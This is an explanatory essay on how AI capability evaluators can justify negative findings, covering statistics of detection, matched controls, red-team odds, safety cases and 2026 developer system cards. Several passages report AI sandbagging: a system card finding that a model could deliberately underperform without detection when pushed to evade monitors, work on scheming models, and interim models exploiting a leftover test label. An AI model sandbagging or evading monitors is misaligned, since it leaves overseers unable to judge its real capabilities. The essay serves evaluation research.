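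The detection rate also depends on how strong the capability is. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models a set of tests ordered by the level of danger each can detect. Tests above the model's true level always fail, and tests below it succeed at some rate *r*. If *r* is constant, the chance of detecting that a model has crossed a threshold is 1 − e^(−*rd*), where *d* is the model's distance above the threshold. With *r* = 2, for example, the tests would catch a model one unit above the threshold 86% of the time, but one a tenth of a unit above it only 18% of the time. Evaluators who claim inability should therefore report how strong a capability their procedure could have detected.

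### The matched alternative and the transfer assumption

The matched alternative provides evidence about *q*. If the procedure elicits the alternative in 18 of 20 runs, 90% is a reasonable estimate of how often it works. A single success is much weaker evidence. Even ten successes in ten runs show only that the procedure works at least 74% of the time, at 95% confidence (0.05^(1/10)). A detection rate of 74% would multiply the odds of inability by about 3.9.

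The estimate carries over to the target only under the transfer assumption, that a procedure that works for the alternative would also have worked for the target if the model were capable of it. Suppose this assumption holds with probability *t* = 0.5. Where it holds, the detection rate is 0.9. Where it does not, the evaluator is back to the 0.3 of a test without a useful control. The overall detection rate is then

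*q* = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6

and a failure raises the probability of inability from 50% to 71%, not 91%.

The success rate on the alternative can't be used to estimate *t*, which depends on how well the alternative matches the target, including whether the alternative is easier and whether the model is sandbagging only on the target. In the example, a perfect success rate on the alternative would raise the final probability only from 71% to 74%. A better match that raised *t* to 0.9 would raise the final probability to 86%.

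Repeating the test does not solve this problem, because a failure of transfer affects every repetition. Suppose the procedure never works on the target when the assumption is false. The detection rate for one attempt is then 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Treating ten failed attempts as independent would multiply the odds by 1/0.55¹⁰, or nearly 400. The correct factor is about 2, because a capable model would still have a 50% chance of failing all ten. The factor cannot exceed 1/(1 − *t*), however many attempts the evaluator makes.

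A second model known to have the capability can serve as another positive control. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends using one to measure the detection rate. This control requires an assumption about transfer between models rather than between behaviours, so an evaluator who uses both controls depends less on either assumption. To estimate *q*, an evaluator could also collect cases in which a model is known to have both behaviours and the procedure has brought out the alternative. If the procedure also brings out the target in 12 of 20 such cases, 0.6 is a sensible estimate.

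### Zero successes out of what?

Sampling error is a separate problem, because a model that fails every trial may still have a nonzero success rate. The number of trials limits how high that rate could plausibly be. If the true success rate is *p*, the model fails *n* independent trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the upper 95% confidence bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

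| Independent trials, all failures | Success rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 200 | 1.5% |

The evaluator has to decide what counts as a trial. If one fine-tuned copy of a model fails 200 questions, the bound of 1.5% applies to that copy's answers. To claim that the training procedure does not produce the capability, the evaluator has to count training runs, and here there is only one. Ten runs with 200 questions each provide 2,000 answers, but if none of the runs learns the target, up to 26% of future runs might still learn it.

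The distinction matters most where training succeeds only some of the time. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined five sizes of Pythia, a family of small open language models, with ten training runs per size that differed in their random starting weights. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. All ten runs learned it at 160 and at 410 million parameters, but only some did at smaller sizes. The ability appeared abruptly, at a different point in each run that learned it. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) suggests that such differences arise because capabilities compete for a small model's limited capacity, with the starting weights and the order of the data influencing which ones it acquires.

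Suppose that 40% of runs learn the target well and the rest not at all. A single run would fail 60% of the time, and testing it on more questions would not show that other runs could succeed. Three runs would all fail 22% of the time, and ten runs only 0.6% of the time.

Published figures sometimes mix counts of prompts with counts of responses. Kaur discusses Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. The result therefore supports an estimate of the rate per prompt (between 0.33% and 3.09%, at 95% confidence) but not the rate per response, which matters because users receive responses.

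### Testing the difference between the two behaviours

If training significantly improved the alternative (*p* < 0.05) but not the target, it does not follow that the two behaviours differ. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, gives the example of two identical experiments with *p*-values of 0.005 and 0.2. The first looks like strong evidence and the second like none, but the results are 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors from zero. The difference between them is about 1.1 times its own standard error, which could easily be chance.

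The mistake is common. *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences* (Olivier, Brown and colleagues, 2026) checked 200 papers whose titles claimed that an effect depended on sex. In 111, the researchers had tested males and females separately and treated a significant result in only one sex as a difference between the sexes. Only 48 papers supported the claim in the title with a suitable test.

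The suitable test is an interaction test, which checks whether one change is larger than the other. In another invented example, an evaluator asks 40 questions about each behaviour before training and 40 after.

| | Before | After | Gain | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative | 10 of 40 | 20 of 40 | 25 points | 0.02 |
| Target | 10 of 40 | 16 of 40 | 15 points | 0.15 |
| Difference between the gains | | | 10 points | 0.50 |

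The standard error of each gain is about 10 points. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 15 points, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from −19 to +39 points. This range includes zero, so the data do not show that training helped one behaviour more than the other. If the claim is about the training procedure, the evaluator should repeat the calculation with each run's gain as a single observation.

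#### Showing that a gain is negligible

A significant interaction would show that the behaviours differ, but not that the target failed to improve. To show that, the evaluator needs an equivalence test. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the usual procedure. The evaluator first chooses the smallest effect that would matter, which sets an upper and a lower limit, and then runs two one-sided tests to check whether the true effect could be above the upper limit or below the lower one. If the data reject both possibilities, any remaining effect is too small to matter. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) gives a shortcut with the same result, which is to check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the limits.

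Suppose a gain of 5 points on the target would matter, and the score rises from 25% to 26%. With 400 questions before training and 400 after, the 90% interval for the gain runs from about −4 to +6 points, so the gain is not significant but might still be large enough to matter. With 1,000 questions each time, the interval runs from about −2 to +4, which rules out a gain of 5 points for that trained copy.

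Researchers often skip this step. *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* (Farrar, Vernouillet and colleagues, 2023) found 44 paper titles that rested on a non-significant result, 37 of which stated that there was no effect. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that studies of whether a model helps people do harm use equivalence tests and be large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern.

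### Two verdicts on GPT-2's grammar

A dispute over GPT-2 shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. In "I know who you talked with yesterday", the word "who" is a filler, and the empty place after "with", where a name could stand, is a gap. English normally forbids a gap inside the subject of a clause but allows one if a second gap follows. The first gap is then called a parasitic gap. The sentence "I know who the story about is likely to damage severely" has gaps after "about" and "damage". Putting "the campaign" after "damage" fills the second gap and makes the sentence ungrammatical.

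Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, tested whether language models learn this rule from text. If they do not, that would support the view that children rely on innate knowledge to learn it. Lan and colleagues used surprisal, which is −log₂ of the probability a model gives a word, so one extra bit of surprisal means half the probability. One of their sentences can continue with "soon", which leaves the gap open, or with "you", which fills it. GPT-2 gave these surprisals:

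| Beginning of the sentence | "you" | "soon" | "you" minus "soon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| I know **who** Bob's talking to is about to bother … | 4.14 | 22.98 | −18.84 |
| I know **that** Bob's talking to Jennifer is about to bother … | 5.77 | 23.34 | −17.57 |

Lan and colleagues used two criteria. The first, direct preference, requires the grammatical "soon" to be less surprising than "you" after "who". GPT-2 met this criterion for 5.6% of 8,064 sentence sets. The second, a difference in differences (a kind of interaction), requires the preference for "soon" over "you" to be stronger after "who" than after "that", whichever word the model prefers overall. GPT-2 met this criterion for 68.8% of the sets. It fails both criteria in the example above. Lan and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 and the smaller models had not learned an adequate approximation of the rule.

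Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock (2025), in *Exploring Gaps in the APS*, reached the opposite conclusion about GPT-2. They object that direct preference compares different words. "You" is far more common than "soon", and across the original sentences the words that fill the gap were on average about 11.5 bits less surprising than the adverbs. The second criterion partly corrects for this, but its sentences differ in two ways, because "that" replaces "who" and a name also fills the first gap.

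Pistotti and colleagues therefore wrote new sentences in which only "who" and "that" alternate, and measured surprisal at the same word each time. They used 33 sets covering every combination of the two gaps.

| First gap | Second gap | Change in surprisal when "who" replaces "that" |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | −2.61 bits |
| Filled | Open | −3.50 bits |
| Open | Filled | +1.32 bits |
| Filled | Filled | +4.22 bits |

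All four effects were significant. After "who", GPT-2 assigned lower surprisal to an open second gap and higher surprisal to a filled one, as expected if it had learned the rule. On the same sentences, the two older criteria gave 51.5% and 87.9%.

These results show that GPT-2 connects "who" with a later gap even in complicated sentences. They are weaker evidence that it knows the rule about parasitic gaps, because a model that had learned only that "who" needs a gap somewhere would pass most of the four tests. The figures in the table also allow an interaction test that holds the first gap constant. "Who" shifts GPT-2's preference towards an open second gap by 7.7 bits (4.22 + 3.50) when the first gap is filled, but by only 3.9 bits (1.32 + 2.61) when the first gap is open. GPT-2 seems to treat the first gap as partly satisfying "who", although under the rule a gap inside the subject cannot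 do so alone. It still did not reliably prefer the grammatical continuation.

Better test sentences may also explain part of the change. A companion paper, *Evaluating The Impact of Stimulus Quality in Investigations of LLM Language Performance* (2025), notes that "Bob's talking to" can also mean "Bob is talking to". Removing sentences of that type raised direct preference only from 5.6% to 7.0%. Direct preference rose to 60% with ten new sentence sets, but ten is a very small sample, and the new sets differed from the old ones in several other ways.

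Lan and colleagues also ran a kind of positive control by retraining a smaller model on Wikipedia plus 200 sentences, which included simpler examples of parasitic gaps. Its score on the second criterion rose from 14.4% to 65.5%, so the network could learn more about the pattern than it had from Wikipedia alone, though they retrained it only once. Its direct preference score rose only from 1.3% to 5.3%. If the retrained model had learned the rule, direct preference has a very low detection rate, and GPT-2's score of 5.6% is weak evidence of inability.

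The dispute is about what a small model learns from limited text, not what language models can do in general. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 judges English parasitic gaps almost perfectly.

### How much a clean result can prove

Kaur applies the same reasoning about odds to red-team evaluations, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output. The two hypotheses are that the model's risk is elevated and that it is acceptable. Let *q*₁ be the probability that one trial produces harm if the risk is elevated, and *q*₀ the probability if it is acceptable. If *n* independent trials produce no harm, the odds of acceptable risk rise by a factor of

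[(1 − *q*₀)/(1 − *q*₁)]ⁿ

With one trial and *q*₀ = 0, this is the formula for inability given earlier. The factor depends on the gap between the two rates as well as on the number of trials, as Kaur's illustrative figures show:

| Procedure | *q*₁ | *q*₀ | Factor after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 fixed prompts | 0.1% | 0.05% | 1.3 |
| 5 expert campaigns that succeed against nearly every model | 90% | 85% | 7.6 |
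| 1 expert campaign that rarely succeeds against acceptable models | 90% | 10% | 9 |

One discriminating campaign gives stronger evidence than five undiscriminating ones, and matching it would take about 4,400 of the fixed prompts. Testers who report only how often their attacks succeed give *q*₁ but not *q*₀, so readers cannot tell how strongly a failed attack supports inability. If the claim is that a model did not already have a capability, heavy fine-tuning raises *q*₀ as well as *q*₁, because it can teach the model that capability.

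Kaur argues against dismissing fixed benchmarks altogether. If a model's harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, 458 clean prompts shift the odds tenfold toward the lower rate. If both rates are a hundred times lower, the same shift takes about 46,000 prompts. The strength of evidence needed depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Someone who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay needs the odds to shift by a factor of 100, which takes 915 clean prompts at the higher rates and about 92,000 at the lower ones.

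These calculations compare two rates of harm, whereas inability means a rate of zero. One genuine success refutes a claim of inability, but it may not count against the lower of two nonzero rates. For example, if the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, a single harmful output in 520 prompts is evidence for 0.5%, because a rate of 1% would usually produce about five.

#### One-sided and sequential tests

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) treats the problem as a one-sided test. The evaluator chooses a threshold *p*₀ and assumes that the model succeeds at least that often unless the results are sufficiently unlikely under that assumption. With a threshold of 1% and a 5% error rate, 299 trials without a success are enough to conclude that the success rate is below 1%. But if the true rate is 0.1%, the model will succeed at least once in 299 trials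 about 26% of the time, and the test will fail to support that conclusion even though it is true. At the same true rate, a test that allows one success in 473 trials supports the conclusion 92% of the time, with the same 5% error rate. The paper finds that several widely cited evaluations had too few trials to support their negative claims at the thresholds their policies imply.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also describe a sequential test, in which the evaluator updates the evidence after every trial and stops when it is strong enough. To compare success rates of 0.1% and 1%, for example, each failure multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each success divides them by 10. With error rates of 5% in both directions, the evaluator stops when the product of these factors reaches 19 or 1/19. If the model never succeeds, this takes about 325 trials. They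 report that the test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. The evaluator must choose the stopping rule in advance, because checking an ordinary test repeatedly and stopping at a favourable moment raises the error rate.

Testing more capabilities raises the chance of mistakenly declaring at least one absent. A Bonferroni correction, one of two that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive, divides the permitted error rate by the number of capabilities. For ten capabilities and a threshold of 1%, it raises the number of clean trials needed for each from 299 to 528. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such strict corrections can hide real risks. The two recommendations are compatible because they concern opposite errors. Vaccaro and colleagues assume at the outset that the model gives no harmful help, so a strict correction makes danger harder to detect, whereas Bukkapatnam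 and Karuturi assume the capability is present, so it becomes harder to declare a model safe.

#### What independence leaves out

Both methods assume that trials are independent, but evaluators often write many prompts from a few templates. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 200 prompts carry about as much information as 105 independent ones, and the upper bound after zero successes rises from 1.5% to roughly 2.8%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly. The parasitic-gap sentences have the same problem, because Lan and colleagues built all 8,064 sets from a small stock of words and patterns.

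Adaptive testing makes the problem worse. If an expert tries a hundred prompts, choosing each one based on the last answer, the whole campaign counts as one trial, not a hundred independent ones. To get a second trial, someone has to start again without using what the expert learned in the first.

The tested prompts may also differ from those the model will receive in use. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the harmful prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Real attacks may resemble the test prompts more closely than ordinary queries do, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) study when success on some tasks can support a claim about a whole family of tasks.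 Independence alone does not guarantee that it can.

Finally, a single fault can affect every trial. If a capable model has a 5% chance of failing all the trials because of a broken grader, an unsuitable prompt or deliberate underperformance, no number of trials can multiply the odds of inability by more than 20.

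## Stating the result and using it in a safety decision

The people who decide whether to release a model rarely see the calculations behind a finding. Many see only one sentence, so that sentence has to include the limits of the test.

### Wording the finding

Model P is the vision-language model from the earlier example, which judged the positions of a square and a ring. An evaluator who had fine-tuned it without success might write:

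> Vision-language models cannot understand containment.

This sentence generalises from one model to all of them, from failed training to impossibility, and from a task with two shapes to a whole concept. With invented figures, a defensible version would be:

> Fine-tuning on 6,400 examples did not teach Model P (release 2.1) to judge whether a square was inside a ring when it had to answer directly. It averaged 67% on new pictures over five runs, the same score it would get by always answering "no". With the same pictures, answer format and grader, 400 examples taught it to judge whether the square was above the ring (96% over five runs). The ring may have made the square harder to see. The evaluators did not try written reasoning or other training methods.

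| Part of the finding | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Model and release | A later release may succeed |
| Procedure and budget | Someone with more examples or better tools may get further |
| Matched alternative and the one difference | Readers can look for a second difference that the evaluators missed |
| Both results, with the number of runs | A failure means little if the alternative barely succeeded |
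| Causes of failure still open | Readers can see what to test next |

A summary can be shorter if it keeps the procedure and the contrast: "6,400 examples did not teach Model P to judge 'inside', although 400 taught it to judge 'above'." It should say "did not teach" because "cannot" would be a prediction about every later attempt. If Model P had failed to learn "above" too, the evaluators should call the test inconclusive. "We found no evidence of the capability" would be literally true, but many readers would take it to mean that the model lacks it.

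### Inability arguments in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The nuclear, aviation and railway industries already use them. For AI, the simplest kind is an inability argument, which is that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried and nobody stopped it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one as a list of capabilities the system must not have, with evidence that it lacks each, but does not claim that such an argument would be sufficient.

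Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work out an inability argument for cyberattacks. It runs from a general claim down to test results:

1. The system poses no unacceptable cyber risk if the developer releases it.
2. Attacks are either of a known kind or new. The developer tests for the known kinds and monitors for new ones after release.
3. For known attacks, the developer lists risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In one, the system enables a "technical non-expert" to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as an attacker one level higher, a cybersecurity apprentice, could. The developer has to test at least the easiest attacks, because a system that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
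4. Proxy tasks stand in for each attack. Here they are puzzles in which the model has to find a string hidden in a practice system. The pass marks come from how well people at different levels of skill do.
5. The evaluators run the tasks in several ways, for example with the model working alone and with people using it as an assistant.
6. The system scores below the pass mark.
7. Neither weak elicitation nor sandbagging explains the low score.

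Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", ways a claim could turn out to be false. For example, a developer under commercial pressure might choose tasks the system does badly.

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) considers AI systems that secretly pursue goals their developers did not intend. It breaks capability testing into four steps. Evaluators map the capabilities a harmful act would require and how they depend on one another, choose tasks that measure these capabilities, estimate the probability that the model can do each task, and combine the estimates into an overall probability.

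Between them, the two accounts rely on the following assumptions, and a minimal-pair control supports only some of them:

| Assumption | What a minimal-pair control adds |
|---|---|
| The developer has considered every relevant way of causing harm | Nothing |
| The tasks cover all the capabilities involved | Nothing |
| A model that fails the proxy tasks would also fail at the real act | Nothing |
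| The pass marks separate harmless levels of skill from dangerous ones | Nothing |
| The prompts, tools and training were good enough | Support, by excluding faults that would have affected both behaviours |
| The model did not sandbag | Support only against sandbagging that would have affected both behaviours |

The control does not show that the test is a good proxy for real-world danger, because both tasks in the pair are test tasks. Suppose a model fails puzzles in which it has to find a flaw by reading a program, but solves matched puzzles in which it is given the flaw's location. This is good evidence that the model could not find such flaws by reading. But a real attacker might find the flaw with an automated scanner and need the model only for the rest of the attack, so the model could still be dangerous even though the elicitation was adequate.

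The assumption about sandbagging has become harder to defend since 2024, when Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could deliberately underperform without detection when testers pushed it to evade its monitors. Balesni and colleagues propose three defences: showing that the model is incapable of sandbagging, monitoring it for signs that it intends to underperform, and preventing sandbagging, for example by fine-tuning. The system card's finding weakens the second defence.

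### Evidence that the elicitation was adequate

For the most demanding cases, Goemans and colleagues expect evaluators to keep improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further work brings little gain. The developer can support the claim that elicitation was adequate with records of this work, independent reviews and regular checks of public leaderboards for better techniques. This evidence shows how much effort the evaluators made, and success on a matched alternative adds evidence that the effort worked on a similar task.

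The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises the checklist its researchers follow. Before an experiment, they choose a baseline and a type of analysis, and run a pilot study. They keep test material out of the data they use for development. They fix obvious failures, give the model suitable tools, and try every prompting technique that could help. They also report experiments that brought no improvement, so colleagues do not repeat them. According to the institute, elicitation can improve performance as much as training with five to twenty times more computing power.

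The summary does not mention matched alternatives, but one would fit well in the pilot study. If the procedure fails to elicit the alternative there, the researchers can fix the procedure before the main test. The techniques the summary names, such as giving the model tools or choosing the best of several answers, do not change the model's weights, so a negative finding based only on these techniques does not apply to an attacker who can fine-tune the model.

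### Barnett and Thiergart's objections

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that safety cases rely too heavily on evaluations. They list the assumptions behind a negative finding, including valid proxy tasks and adequate elicitation, and conclude that developers cannot currently justify many of them. A proxy task is valid only if a model that cannot do it also cannot do the dangerous task. An AI system acting on its own might do the dangerous task in a way that no human would and that does not require the proxy skill. Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators make developers publish and justify their assumptions, have outside experts review them, and halt development if the justification is inadequate.

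Their second paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), goes further and argues that evaluations can establish lower limits on capability but never upper ones. Its main example is a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of software flaws of a common type. When another team gave the same model a better scaffold (the software that organises its work and gives it tools), the model exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

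Goemans and colleagues offer part of the answer. They recommend setting pass marks low enough that a moderate improvement by an attacker would not make the model dangerous, and they treat a safety case as something the developer revises as new evidence appears. A low pass mark protects against small gains, but a jump from 5% to 71% would exceed most margins.

Another answer is that a release decision may not need an absolute upper limit. If the danger is misuse by people, the evaluators have to get more out of the model than attackers could. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this can work in principle, particularly if only the evaluators can fine-tune the model or use a version without safety training. They add that current evaluations fall short of this standard, and that evaluators lose their advantage if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them.

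Their argument is therefore decisive against the claim that no procedure could bring out a capability, but not against the narrower claim that no procedure could do so within a budget larger than any likely attacker's. It is also strong for systems that act on their own, because there is no human attacker whose budget could set the standard. A minimal-pair control would not necessarily have exposed the problem with GPT-4 Turbo. If the alternative task had not needed the missing tools, the model would have succeeded at it with the poor scaffold, and the evaluators would have wrongly inferred that the model was incapable of the original task.

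### When the target is too dangerous to train

Evaluators who successfully fine-tune a model on a dangerous target create a dangerous model. OpenAI accepted this risk in 2025. Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models, it trained the larger one to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking, as an attacker with the weights might. The resulting model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" risk threshold in both areas. Direct training made sense here because anyone would soon be able to attempt it. But it requires strict security, and the evaluators need expertise and training data at least as good as an attacker's.

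Evaluators can instead use a harmless twin, a task that should require the same capability as the dangerous target without producing anything dangerous. The twin replaces the target in the pair, so it needs its own matched alternative. For example, the twin might be to find and correct an error in a harmless laboratory procedure, and the alternative to correct the same kind of error after being told which step is faulty. If the model fails only the twin, it probably has trouble finding the error.

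The drawback is an extra step in the inference. Suppose the evaluators are 90% sure that the model lacks the twin capability, and that 80% of models without it would also lack the dangerous one. The probability that the model lacks the dangerous capability is then 72% (0.9 × 0.8), plus the chance that it has the twin capability but lacks the dangerous one. More training and testing on the twin can raise the 90% but not the 80%.

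The evaluators need evidence about the twin to support the 80%. They can give several models both the twin and the least dangerous real tasks that still require the capability. If a model fails the twin but does the real task, the twin is not a necessary step, and a few such cases would make it useless for an inability argument. Specialists can also list the routes to the dangerous result and check that every one requires the skill the twin tests.

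A model has less reason to refuse or hold back on a harmless twin than on the real target. Success on the twin is therefore a useful warning even if the model refuses every dangerous request. Failure is less reassuring, because the model may have learned more about the dangerous subject than about the harmless one.

### How developers justified negative findings in 2026

OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra relies on harmless stand-ins of this kind. OpenAI concluded that the model had not reached its "Critical" threshold for biology, which includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. The evidence was four tests in which the model predicted the results of laboratory experiments. OpenAI also ran three of these tests on a helpful-only version of the model, which does not refuse.

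| What the model predicted | Astra | Helpful-only version | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well altered virus shells assemble | 0.528 | Not reported | 0.600 |
| How single changes affect a human protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| How well certain viruses enter cells | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Mutations in a virus that infects bacteria, and in its host's DNA (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

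OpenAI describes the thresholds as preliminary and difficult to set, and drew on a survey of 14 outside experts for three of them. The conclusion therefore depends on how the thresholds were set, and on how well these predictions reflect real weapons work, as much as on the scores. The helpful-only version also did slightly worse than Astra on the human protein, so removing refusals does not guarantee a model's best performance.

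OpenAI compared Astra with earlier models, simple programs and experts' expectations, but not with a matched alternative. Some of these comparisons provide part of the evidence that a matched alternative would. On the virus shells, for example, a simple baseline scored 0.288 and Astra scored 0.528. This shows that Astra could read the data and submit usable predictions, so a broken test does not explain why it missed the threshold.

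A test that OpenAI was about to retire shows what can go wrong without a control. The model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, but the instructions did not say that exactly one would. Astra and its helpful-only version both scored 0.0%, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. Random guessing among the five would score 20%, so the zeros may partly reflect how the models answered, for instance by naming several proteins or none, rather than what they knew. OpenAI also found that some interim versions had used a label left in the test software to work out that there was one right answer.

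A matched alternative would be easy to add to the test on the human protein. The evaluators could keep the protein, files, tools and scoring, but replace the laboratory measurements with values calculated from a simple rule. Real measurements contain random error, which limits even a perfect predictor, so the evaluators should add a similar amount of error to the calculated values. If Astra then scored well, its difficulty with the real data would come from the biology rather than from handling the task. The rule would also have to be about as hard to discover as the real pattern, which is difficult to arrange.

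Refusals can change the conclusion too. On 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.33%, below the 80% threshold. When OpenAI counted refusals and evasive answers as correct, the score rose to 90%. This adjustment prevents a false negative from refusals, but not from a weak prompt or too small a budget. The system card describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what the model can do, since more prompting, fine-tuning or time might reveal more.

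In cybersecurity, OpenAI no longer makes an inability argument. It rated Astra as Critical and relies on safeguards such as monitoring and restricted access.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes, as part of a structured argument about misaligned models, the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It lists as limitations that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes, or could change suddenly as models grow. Naming these possibilities meets part of Barnett and Thiergart's demand that developers declare their assumptions. Anthropic also disclosed that the budget for a biology test of Claude Mythos 5.1 was two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens, so readers can ask whether a larger budget would have changed the result.

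### When a finding expires

A negative finding describes a model together with the tools and methods the evaluators had at the time, so better tools can overturn it without any change to the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, the model Astra scored 63% with the original set-up and 99% with new software connecting it to the test, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post that quotes the test's organisers.

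New models can overturn a finding just as quickly. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models below the Critical level for cybersecurity, then announced that it could no longer rule that level out. In one of OpenAI's internal tests, Sol broke into 1 of 22 practice targets, while the newer Astra broke into 10.

| What has changed | What to do |
|---|---|
| New tools or scaffolding | Repeat both behaviours with the new set-up |
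| A better training method | Train the target with it, and check the alternative again |
| A new model release | Repeat the whole comparison, including the tests before training |
| Published or stolen weights | Reconsider the budget, because attackers can now fine-tune the model for as long as they like |
| A fault in the test or the proxy | Withdraw the finding until the evaluators have repeated the test |

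The pair makes retesting more informative. If a new release still fails the target task but still succeeds at the alternative, the evaluators have some evidence that their old procedure suits the new model.

Developers sometimes apply a finding about one model to another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 bases its risk assessment partly on the model being no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. This is a reasonable first check, but a model that is weaker overall can still be stronger at one task, so a claim about a particular capability needs its own test. The original judgement can also change. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

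Goemans and colleagues recommend attaching a revision protocol to the safety case to explain how the developer will update the case when circumstances change. A separate emergency protocol describes how to take the system offline quickly. They acknowledge that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot withdraw it, so the original safety case has to allow for tools and training methods that do not exist yet.

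### When inability can be proved

In rare cases, a proof can replace all this testing. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) starts from which inputs a system can distinguish. If the system can't distinguish two inputs, it must treat them the same way, so when no answer is right for both, it must get at least one wrong.

Suppose a program converts all text to lower case before a model receives it, and the model must say whether a word began with a capital letter. "Polish" and "polish" reach the model as the same input, so it gives the same answer to both and is wrong about one of them. Better prompts and fine-tuning cannot help, because the information is removed before the text reaches the model. Even this proof applies only to a fixed system, since a tool that reads the original text would remove the limit.

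A model that answers at random may still get both words right by luck. If it answers "yes" with probability *p*, the chance of this is *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most one in four. If the evaluator asks about each word *m* times, the chance of a perfect score is at most 1/4ᵐ, which is less than one in a thousand for five repetitions.

The proof rarely applies to the capabilities that matter in a safety case. As Mahran points out, a system that can copy its prompt can tell any two prompts apart, so its wrong answers must have another cause. Distinguishing the inputs is necessary for a task but not sufficient.

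Mahran also proves that a system that draws every distinction a weaker system draws could, in principle, imitate the weaker system exactly, including its failures. No behavioural test could then tell the two apart, which counts against inability arguments. Mahran concludes that a safety case based only on behaviour has to assume that the model is cooperating.

The theorem shows that such an imitation is possible, but not that a real model could work it out or would choose to. It also applies only to a fixed model. Fine-tuning changes the model, so training on the target can expose a capability that no amount of questioning would reveal. If the evaluators trained the model only on the harmless twin, or did not train it at all, the finding should state that it assumes the model cooperated.
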